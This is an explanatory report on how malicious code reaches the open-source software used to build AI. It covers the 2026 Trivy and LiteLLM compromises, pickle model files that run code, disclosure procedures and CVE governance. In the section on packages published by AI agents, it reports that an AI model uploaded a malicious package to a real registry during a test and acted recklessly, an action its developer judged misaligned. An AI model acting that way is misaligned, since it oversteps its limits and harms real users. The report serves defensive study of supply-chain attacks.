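# How governments and companies work together to keep malicious code out of the software used to build AI

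## The shared software behind AI systems and who looks after it

Most of an AI system is ordinary software. Besides the trained model, a chatbot or coding assistant depends on libraries that do the mathematics, programs that load model files, scanners that look for flaws and scripts that assemble the finished product. Companies write only a small part of this software themselves. They download the rest, usually for free, and thousands of other organisations run the same code. Most of it is open source, which means that anyone may read, change and reuse it. The software that many organisations use to build or run AI systems is called shared tooling, and no single company or government agency controls it.

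Sharing software makes AI development quick and cheap, but it also lets attackers reach many victims easily. In March 2026, for example, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects applications to models from different providers. The people who write the shared tools, the services that distribute them, the companies that depend on them and several government agencies each handle part of the defence.

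### From an install command to a running service

A developer who wants to build an assistant that answers customers' questions might type `pip install crewai`. Pip is the standard installer for Python, the main programming language of AI, and CrewAI is a free framework for building agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Pip looks for CrewAI in a registry, a public service from which developers download packages. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. Unless the developer has pinned a version, pip fetches the newest one that fits. Installing without a pinned version is common. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 40 to 50% of installs of the LiteLLM package simply took the latest version.

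CrewAI needs other packages to work, called its dependencies. Pip installs these, then the packages they need, and so on. CrewAI is a direct dependency of the new assistant because the developer chose it. Everything that arrives through CrewAI is a transitive dependency, and she may never learn the names. LiteLLM can arrive this way. *When security scanners become the weapon*, an analysis by the security company Integrity360, lists CrewAI, MLflow, DSPy and OpenHands among the AI frameworks that bring it in. Installing a package can also immediately run code from it, with the developer's access to files and passwords.

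The assistant also needs a model, which the developer might take from Hugging Face, a company whose site hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. Loading a model file can run code, even though the file looks like a very long table of numbers. One cause is pickle, a Python storage format that lets a file's creator include instructions that the computer carries out while unpacking the numbers. In *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face advises against the format but acknowledges that it will be around for a long time. Another cause is custom code. Some models have an unusual design that the standard loading library does not cover, so their creators supply Python files along with the numbers, and users must switch on a setting called `trust_remote_code` to load them. Those files then run with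 the same rights as any other program on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues examined around 45,000 repositories of this kind on five model-sharing sites.

Once the code works, an automated build pipeline, often called CI/CD, tests it, downloads the dependencies again, packages everything to run on a server and puts the service online. To do this, the pipeline needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to other systems. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that one pipeline may hold credentials for package registries, model registries and the company's live servers at once. An intruder who gets into the pipeline can tamper with whatever it produces.

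Cesarano and Monperrus map this whole chain in four layers. Three follow the life of a model: software that collects and prepares data, software that trains the model, and software for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. The fourth is a common base of containers, pipelines and monitoring tools that the other layers rely on. To measure the chain, they chose 48 open-source projects with documented production use, including at least one for each job in the chain. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages. Together, this software contains about 392 million lines of code. The 48 projects themselves account for only 82.6 million of those lines, 51 million of them in the common base. An operator who chooses these projects therefore also takes on nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects themselves.

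These figures describe a composite, since few companies would run all 48 projects together, and a language model helped draw up the list of candidates. In other respects the count is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, or links that appear only at run time, such as those to graphics-card drivers. The proportions are probably more reliable than the totals.

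Developers' own complaints give some idea of where trouble arises. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, started from models on Hugging Face with at least one download and one "like", followed links from the models' pages to GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. A search for security keywords caught only about 1% of the discussions, so they trained a language classifier for the job and ended with 312,868 posts about security. They then drew a sample of 753 and sorted by hand the problems and remedies in each. Problems with systems and software came up 945 times and problems with external tools and services 339 times. Models accounted for 164 and data for 77. (One post could contain several.)

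The 945 software entries that Nguyen and colleagues counted include accidents as well as attacks. The largest group, with 325 entries, is crashes and version conflicts that many security teams would file as plain bugs. Without that group, the software count drops to 620, which is still more than the other three categories combined. A harder problem is that developers report what they notice, and a crash is much easier to notice than a poisoned dataset. The study is therefore weak evidence about which attacks would do the most harm, though it is good evidence about where developers' effort goes. Even so, most of the problems AI developers report are of a kind that package maintainers and registries have handled for years. The remedies in the sample follow the same pattern, with 658 for software and tools, 33 for models and 6 for data.

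### Flaws and malicious code

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. A malicious package is a package, or one version of it, into which someone has deliberately put harmful code. Both reach users through the same install command, and the same databases often list both. But GitHub, which runs one of the large public databases, tells users to update a package that has a vulnerability and to remove one that is malicious.

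A package with a vulnerability still does its job, and once someone finds the flaw, the maintainer can release a corrected version. Users who install it before an attacker exploits the flaw come to no harm. Malicious code, however, can do harm as soon as it is installed. Nobody can patch code whose purpose is to steal, so GitHub's automatic update tool offers no update for malware, according to GitHub's *Advisory Database supports malware advisories* (2022). If attackers have hijacked a legitimate package, users can at least go back to the last clean version.

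Removing a malicious package does not end the threat either, because a stolen key works from any computer until its owner cancels it. OSV's *MAL-2026-6582* (2026), a notice in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, gives the usual warning that any machine that had the package should be treated as fully compromised, that every secret on it should be replaced from a different machine, and that deleting the package may not remove everything the attacker left behind. Some of the stolen credentials may belong to maintainers, and attackers can use those to poison other packages.

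Much of what agencies and companies can usefully do depends on this difference. For example, keeping a flaw secret gives its maintainer time to fix it, so in coordinated vulnerability disclosure the finder reports it privately and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. But secrecy about a malicious version only leaves it available for longer. npm therefore asks people to report flaws privately to the maintainers and malware to its own security team, which removes the package and publishes an advisory, a notice of what is affected and what to do.

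GitHub's reviewers verify which versions a flaw affects before the company alerts anyone, but it publishes malware reports without human review. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that a queue of several days would favour the attacker. Without review, a false report could label a harmless package as malicious, so GitHub limits the number of new notices per batch and can withdraw a whole batch.

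PyPI recommends that developers set their installers to refuse new versions for a short period, such as three days, so that researchers have time to find any malware in them. This setting also delays fixes for security flaws, so PyPI advises an exception for security updates. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, helps to locate a malicious version only after someone has recognised it as malicious.

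Official records do not neatly separate accidental vulnerabilities from deliberately malicious code. CVE, the public system that gives each known vulnerability a unique number, mainly covers honest mistakes. But a compromised release of Rank Math SEO PRO, a website add-on, also received a CVE number after users downloaded copies containing malware over about eleven hours in October 2026, as CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that nearly half of the reported "vulnerabilities" in npm were packages built to do harm. Statistics on vulnerabilities in shared software can therefore measure different things, depending on how much malicious code they include.

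### Who can do what

Maintainers are the people or teams with the right to publish new versions of a package, and only they can repair it at the source. A registry's administrators can stop a bad release for everyone by blocking downloads. They do not inspect packages before publication, and could hardly do so on PyPI, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) notes that many registries require little more than an email address and a username from publishers, although PyPI has also required a second login factor since 2024.

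Hugging Face fills the registry's role for models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file at each change and warns visitors about repositories that contain an unsafe one. AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can cancel stolen keys to their own models and can fund security work. In March 2026, those three and four other donors gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry body within the Linux Foundation, helps manage that money. OpenSSF cannot remove a package or order a fix, but it can get competitors to share what they know, for instance in its public database of malicious packages. GitHub now uses that database for alerts covering eight programming ecosystems.

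Four US agencies have a part in this:

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect software, and it keeps the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities already in use by attackers.
- The NSA, an intelligence agency, can learn about foreign attackers by intercepting their communications.
- The FBI can investigate crimes, seize servers with a court's permission and make arrests.
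- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes the technical standards on which federal rules draw and runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE entries.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and can use GCHQ's intelligence when helping British organisations under attack. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has the legal power to warn the public against a named product. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives reports from across the Union. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) discusses how this duty affects maintainers.

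CISA's role with private companies and volunteers is mostly advisory. Its July 2026 guide to open-source software is for federal agencies and covers patching, risk assessment and responsible participation in open-source projects (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's acting chief included partnerships among its priorities in an internal memo that November. CISA has little choice but to work with partners, because it depends on registries and code that belong to others.

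### Why separate effort falls short

Maintainers spend time securing their packages, often without pay. If a package turns malicious, the losses fall on users the maintainer cannot contact, because registries count downloads but do not pass on names. Users install LiteLLM, for example, 15 to 20 million times a week. Companies also have little incentive to pay for an audit of a shared library, since their competitors get the benefit for free. One answer is to pool money. The jobs of Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, two security specialists who work on PyPI, depend on Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is uncertain whether such funding will last. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues for sustained investment after a run of flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites. The Linux Foundation says that maintainers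 already receive more AI-generated reports of flaws than they can handle.

No one sees the whole chain, either. PyPI's staff can tell how often people downloaded a malicious version of a package, but not what it stole from their machines. A company knows its own network, and a government agency knows what victims and its sources report. CVE, the official system for numbering vulnerabilities, covers little of what developers discuss. Of the 312,868 security posts that Nguyen and colleagues gathered, 320 had a link to a CVE entry.

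The gap is wider for models and data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate this withdrawal, because no software linked the dataset to those models. Warnings about models also don't reliably reach the people who use them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), who also ran the study of developers' posts, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a public scanning service had flagged as unsafe. They report in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that 3,757 of them appeared in code, across more than 5,000 repositories. A name in a file does not prove that anyone ran the model, and scanners make mistakes. But the researchers found no sign, in the recurring patterns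 of use they extracted, that developers checked where a model had come from.

A company can protect itself fairly well by pinning every version, keeping its own copies of packages and refusing new releases for a few days. These precautions would have kept the poisoned LiteLLM out of many organisations. They work less well as a general answer, because somebody has to examine a new release while cautious users wait, and a company with 11,508 packages in its stack will not do that alone.

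## How malicious code has reached AI developers

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names one typo away from those of popular packages. It does harm only when somebody installs the wrong package. In the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, however, the attackers had stolen the means to publish new versions of the genuine package, so developers who typed the correct name received the malicious code. PyPI notes that each theft of keys can lead to another poisoned package. LiteLLM was involved in such thefts twice in seven months.

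### A security scanner as the way in

The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security. Developers run Trivy in their build pipelines to check software for known vulnerabilities before release. Scanners are attractive targets because they run automatically in many organisations, often in the same environment as the pipeline's credentials.

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline on GitHub and extracted a powerful access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers still had access, which they used on 19 March.

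That evening they published a malicious version of the scanner, numbered 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons, trivy-action and setup-trivy, which many pipelines on GitHub use to install and run Trivy. A pipeline usually refers to an add-on by a version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough access can move a tag. The attackers moved nearly all of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, so pipelines that had requested the same version for years received that code without any change to their settings.

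Each malicious entry in the project's history had the same author, date and description as the genuine entry it replaced, and GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. A close look could still reveal the forgery, because some entries dated 2021 or 2022 directly followed code written in March 2026. Pipelines that identified the add-on by the full fingerprint of its code, rather than by a tag, kept running the clean version.

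The malicious code in the add-ons collected cloud credentials, access tokens and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. It then started the real scan, so users saw the report they expected.

Aqua Security says that the Trivy team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it began. But according to the company's own list of exposure periods, the malicious scanner was available until 21:42, and the altered trivy-action until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the first change. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy as container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs) and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

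Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its paid product. The company builds that product separately, from a copy of Trivy that receives changes late and only after a security review. This delay is similar to the waiting period PyPI recommends to developers.

The malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for attacking badly configured cloud systems. Aqua considers the attribution plausible because the code and its targets resemble the group's earlier work, but acknowledges that other criminals could have used TeamPCP's name.

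### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers ran the Trivy scanner in their build pipeline without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's explanation that all the steps in the pipeline, from testing to publishing, shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing to PyPI as permanent secrets. The compromised scanner could therefore read a publishing key it did not need.

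Any one of three precautions would probably have stopped this attack. A pinned copy of Trivy would have stayed clean, running the scanner in a separate environment would have kept the key hidden from it, and a key that expired within minutes would have been of little use days later. LiteLLM's pipeline had none of these precautions, which was not unusual.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code, which was only in the PyPI packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists two groups as unaffected: people who installed from the source code and users of the official container image, which used pinned dependencies.

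The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, which Python processes whenever it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and secrets stored in a program's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that many companies use to run containers.

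LiteLLM is a rewarding target because a company that buys models from five providers may keep the keys to all five in its LiteLLM proxy. Integrity360 calls the software a "credential aggregator by design", names Stripe and Netflix among the organisations that use it, and puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about 3.4 million a day. Both figures are somewhat higher than PyPI's estimate. Many pipelines download the package every time they run, so the number of organisations using it must be far smaller than the number of downloads.

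### Forty minutes or five hours

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, was the first person to report the malware to PyPI, and the advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) credits him. No scanner had flagged it. According to Snyk, the malware was discovered after a FutureSearch engineer's machine installed the package and ran out of memory. Better-written malware might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

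The LiteLLM project was little help to worried users that day. By 13:03 UTC, hundreds of automated accounts had flooded a public discussion of the attack on GitHub, and someone using the owner's account had closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the accounts of LiteLLM's author. PyPI's staff could act without the maintainers, and they received 13 reports through the site's reporting button.

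Accounts of the attack differ widely on how long the malicious versions were available:

- LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, a window of more than five hours.
- Snyk says approximately three hours, with a quarantine at about 13:38.
- PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which puts the quarantine at about 13:11.

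PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and runs the servers that record downloads. Its timeline also rules out the shortest estimate, 40 minutes. The first report arrived at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If the 40-minute estimate were right, PyPI would have blocked the malicious versions at 11:19, before anyone had reported them.

The longest estimate comes from confusing quarantine with deletion. A quarantine stops further downloads but leaves the files available for investigation. Dholakia and Jaff say that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. That time is a sensible cutoff for a cautious search, because a company's internal copies can outlast a quarantine, but PyPI was no longer distributing the malware by then. Snyk's later time for the quarantine remains unexplained. The best estimate is that the malware could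 be downloaded from PyPI for about two and a half hours.

A security team that trusted the 40-minute figure and searched its records only up to 11:20 would have missed nearly three quarters of the period when the malicious versions were available. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions over the whole period.

PyPI also traces malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package, to the exposure of credentials through Trivy that led to the LiteLLM compromise. Those releases stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

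### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM replaced its keys, separated testing from publishing and hired outside investigators. It also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from an approved pipeline that uses short-lived keys. In October, attackers published malicious code through that improved pipeline.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal service for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys they needed to cancel, but they never cancelled the master key.

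The agents in this experimental service proposed changes to LiteLLM's code, so the service needed access to GitHub. A narrow credential would have been enough, but the service held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with all the owner's powers. GitHub did not require a second login factor from anyone using the token, even for sensitive changes.

On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the service and took the owner's token. The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories that extracted similar tokens from two engineers. The jobs ran within about two minutes, late in the evening UTC, and the attacker deleted the records minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Nobody at LiteLLM reacted for eleven days.

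On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The first attempt failed because the attacker could not get the change approved under the repository's rules. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

As a further safeguard, LiteLLM normally requires a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

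Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule as well. They are probably right that the relaxed rule did not change the outcome. But it meant the attacker had one fewer conspicuous change to make, and the attacker seems to have wanted to avoid such changes, having tried the ordinary approval process before overriding anything. An extra warning probably would not have helped, because it was before five in the morning in California and nobody had stopped the earlier override.

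A malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:39 UTC, and infected container images followed seven minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who had access to the registry hosting them.

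| Stage on PyPI | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 79 minutes | 27 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 72 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Total exposure | 152 minutes | 104 minutes |

Outside researchers found the October malware much sooner, but the response after someone reported it took about as long as in March.

The October code stole more than the March version. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the model providers' keys from the proxy's database, as well as cloud credentials. The malware also installed a backdoor so an attacker could return later. Like version 1.82.8 in March, it ran whenever Python started.

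*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is roughly 470 a minute, compared with about 780 a minute in March. More developers may have been pinning versions or delaying updates by October, but PyPI and Wiz may also have counted downloads differently.

Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March campaign, but the October attacker remained unidentified.

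The October attacker controlled the official release process, whereas the March attackers had bypassed it with a stolen PyPI key. LiteLLM's repairs were well suited to stopping another such theft but offered much less protection against someone who controlled the pipeline. The company acknowledges in its incident log that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The October attacker also got in by a new route, an AI agent service that had been given far more power than its work required.

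The older weakness was credentials that stayed valid when they should not have. Aqua mistakenly left some credentials valid on 1 March. LiteLLM kept permanent publishing keys in its pipeline that month, and in May it left an exposed master key in use. LiteLLM's first notice in October said that the attacker had overcome "multiple independent security controls". The later investigation found that a single token could switch off several of those controls, which suggests they were less independent than the notice claimed.

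### Campaigns across many packages

Attackers sometimes target many packages at once. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Aikido discovered a campaign, called Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was `mistralai`, which developers use to connect to models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models, but the campaign did not affect it because, according to its incident log, its code contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package.

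States also use open-source packages to spread malicious code. In July 2026, Amazon attributed a campaign against open-source packages to North Korea. North Korean operators had targeted developers before. In 2023, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a campaign in which people posing as employers invited programmers to job interviews and got them to run code containing a malicious npm package. Attackers don't need a stolen publishing key for this method. The victim runs the code because it appears to be part of a job application, often on a computer that also holds credentials for a current employer.

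### Model files that run code

A pickle file can run code because it stores objects as a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild them.

Some objects, such as a list of numbers, are easy to rebuild, but others need a particular function to put them together. The format therefore lets a file specify a function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function. Normally the function assembles part of a model, but a malicious file can specify one that runs commands on the computer. Python cannot distinguish the functions a model legitimately needs from others, and the commands run while the file is loading, before the user has started using the model.

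In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's machine. Some of the uploads may have been researchers' experiments, so the count is not a measure of criminal activity.

A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag because their creators had packed the files in an unusual way that it could not read properly. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and improved the scanner. Pickle files like these are hard to scan reliably because an attacker needs only one dangerous instruction or form of packaging that the scanner does not recognise.

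A safer approach is to keep model files from running code. Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, stores only a model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a leading library for building models, has refused by default to call functions outside an approved list when it loads a pickle file. These measures do not protect people who switch off the restriction or choose to run the custom Python code that accompanies some models.

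Malicious models have so far reached victims more slowly than hijacked packages, because somebody has to find the model and decide to load it. The hijacked LiteLLM package reached tens of thousands of machines and pipelines within hours because they were already set up to install new releases automatically.

### Packages published by AI agents

In 2026, AI systems became a source of malicious packages. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity test. Testers had told the model it was working in a simulation, but Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the model had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and had pursued its task recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment. RubyGems, the registry for Ruby packages,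 also received uploads in 2026 that have been attributed to OpenAI agents.

A registry must first block a harmful package, whether it came from a criminal or from a model operating as if the registry were simulated, because either package can reach real users. Criminals won't help the registry prevent the next one, but an AI company can stop the test, search its records for everything the model published and tell the registry what to remove.

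### Where each attack could have been stopped

The table compares the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises with the two models that ReversingLabs found. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Point of entry | Who noticed | Time to removal | Who could have stopped it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, 19 March 2026 | Credentials that still worked after an earlier break-in | The Trivy team | About 3 hours 20 minutes for the scanner; almost 12 hours for trivy-action | Aqua Security, by cancelling every exposed credential on 1 March |
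| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | PyPI publishing key stolen through Trivy | FutureSearch | 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine | LiteLLM, by pinning Trivy or keeping the key out of its reach |
| LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | Master key exposed in May, which led to the GitHub owner's token | A researcher at Upwind | 1 hour 44 minutes to quarantine on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes for container images | LiteLLM, by cancelling the master key in May |
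| Two models on Hugging Face, reported in 2025 | Pickle files that ran code when loaded | ReversingLabs | Within a day of the report | Hugging Face, with a scanner that could read the files |

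## Reporting flaws and malicious packages

Outsiders discovered the two LiteLLM compromises and the two malicious models on Hugging Face. Anyone who finds such a problem has to decide whom to tell and whether to keep quiet until somebody has dealt with it.

### Two procedures

For an accidental flaw, coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins with a private report to the maintainer that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. The maintainer checks that it is real, judges how serious it is and writes a fix, often in a private copy of the code. Meanwhile, both sides observe an embargo, publishing nothing about the flaw. One of them obtains a CVE number, and the maintainer releases the corrected version with an advisory.

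By convention, the embargo lasts up to 90 days from discovery. If a fix is ready sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after its release before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on Anthropic's effort to find flaws in widely used software with AI, gives both figures. One of those flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's model worked out how to forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to, for example, a particular bank. When Anthropic described the flaw (CVE-2026-5194) in May, wolfSSL had already fixed it, but Anthropic was still withholding its full technical analysis.

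Anyone who finds a malicious package should report it to the registry rather than the maintainer, because the maintainer may be the attacker or may have lost control of the account. During LiteLLM's March compromise, a private message to the maintainer might well have gone to the attackers. Registry staff need only enough evidence to justify a quarantine, which they can lift if the suspicion proves wrong. If they confirm the suspicion, they remove the malicious versions.

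OpenSSF's malicious packages repository, a public malware database, then gives each case an identifier beginning with MAL and lists the affected versions in a format that scanners can read. The warning still has to reach users through those scanners, GitHub's alerts, the project's own notices and the press.

| Step | Vulnerability | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Privately, to the maintainer | To the registry |
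| Checking | Reproduce the flaw and judge its severity | Find enough evidence for a quarantine, then analyse the code |
| Before the remedy | Embargo, by convention up to 90 days | No embargo; the registry blocks downloads |
| Remedy | A corrected version | Removal, a return to the last clean version and new credentials |
| Public record | CVE number and advisory | Entry in a malware database, and sometimes a CVE number too |
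| Message to users | Update | Find out whether you ran it, and assume theft if you did |

An embargo protects users until attackers find the flaw themselves. Whoever wrote a malicious package already knows what it does, so secrecy only keeps its victims from finding out. At the rate developers downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM package in March, another hour of secrecy would have meant about 47,000 more downloads.

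Attackers sometimes find a flaw before the maintainer does. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days for flaws under active attack. Publishing such a flaw would let more attackers exploit it, so waiting still has some value, but each day of waiting also leaves existing victims without a warning.

### A vulnerability number for an act of sabotage

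The Trivy compromise went through both systems. On 23 March 2026, four days after the attackers published their version of the scanner, GitHub assigned the compromise the number CVE-2026-33634. The official record, MITRE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), classifies it as "Embedded Malicious Code", a category in a standard list of software weaknesses.

The CVE number gave everyone a common name for the attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) links it to 23 notices from companies and projects that distribute software. The number also allowed CISA to add the attack to the KEV catalog, which it did on 26 March, according to GCVE's copy of the record (2026). Many security teams have tools that react only to CVE numbers, so they might have missed an attack without one.

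CVE entries identify affected software by version, which works less well when attackers move existing version tags to malicious code, as they did with trivy-action. The database entry at NIST lists every version before 0.35.0 as affected. But a pipeline that ran an older version in January was safe, while one that ran the same version on the night of 19 March had its secrets stolen. To tell whether a pipeline was affected, a security team needs the hours of exposure or the fingerprint of the code that ran.

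Advisories can also mislead users about the remedy. The advisory database of GitLab, a company that hosts source code and build pipelines, lists Trivy 0.69.4 as affected, with the note "Unfortunately, there is no solution available yet." That standard phrase suits a flaw awaiting its fix, but not the Trivy case, where users could go back to a clean version immediately and urgently needed to replace their credentials. Anyone who took the entry literally would have waited for a patch while the thieves used the stolen credentials.

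Severity scores raise a similar difficulty. OSV gives the compromise 9.4 out of 10 and GitLab gives it 8.8, using different versions of the same scoring system. The system rates how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness and how much damage would follow. It was designed for software that somebody might attack, whereas the malicious Trivy attacked every pipeline that ran it. The same score can therefore apply to a machine that is only exposed to attack and to one that has already had data stolen.

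The free-text description, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-33634*, is more useful. It summarises the attack and explains how the clean-up in early March failed. The Trivy team did not cancel all its old credentials at the same time, so for a few days the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones. Engineers can learn a good deal from this description, but a scanner that matches version numbers cannot use it. That is a good reason to file a malware entry as well as a CVE record when somebody sabotages a well-known tool.

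### Who runs CVE and who pays for it

GitHub could assign the Trivy compromise a CVE number itself because it is one of more than 530 CVE Numbering Authorities, which are software companies, research groups and national agencies that assign numbers within their own areas of responsibility. According to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), MITRE, an American research organisation, has helped to run the CVE programme since it began in 1999, under a contract with the US government, and CISA is the only federal sponsor.

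Tod Beardsley, who has sat on the programme's board since 2017 and used to work at CISA, describes how the programme is funded and run in an article for the security company runZero (2026). CISA funds the programme one year at a time. The board governs itself and has 21 full members and three liaisons, mostly from US software companies. CISA holds three of those 24 seats and doesn't appoint anyone to the rest, but Beardsley thinks its funding gives it outsized influence.

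In April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding was about to expire. CISA extended the contract within hours. An agency official later blamed a "broad internal contracting review" and said that operations had continued without disruption. This account appears to be true, but security teams around the world learned that a contracting delay in one government could threaten the numbering system they all used.

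Several alternatives followed. Members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, which they hoped would end the programme's dependence on a single government. GCVE, a European project, offers a more decentralised numbering system. It also carries existing CVE records under its own labels, so the Trivy compromise appears there as GCVE-0-2026-33634. ENISA runs a European Vulnerability Database, which relies on CVE numbers and does not compete with them.

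ENISA has put more effort into expanding its role in CVE. In 2024 it became a numbering authority, an organisation that can assign CVE numbers. In November 2025 it became a "root", which recruits and supervises other authorities. It now wants to be a top-level root, with the same standing as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of numbering authorities are already European. This spreads the work and would make a collapse easier to survive, but it does not replace the American funding.

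### The proposal in Congress

In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to put CVE into federal law. Two Democrats in the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year since 1961, so legislators often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone.

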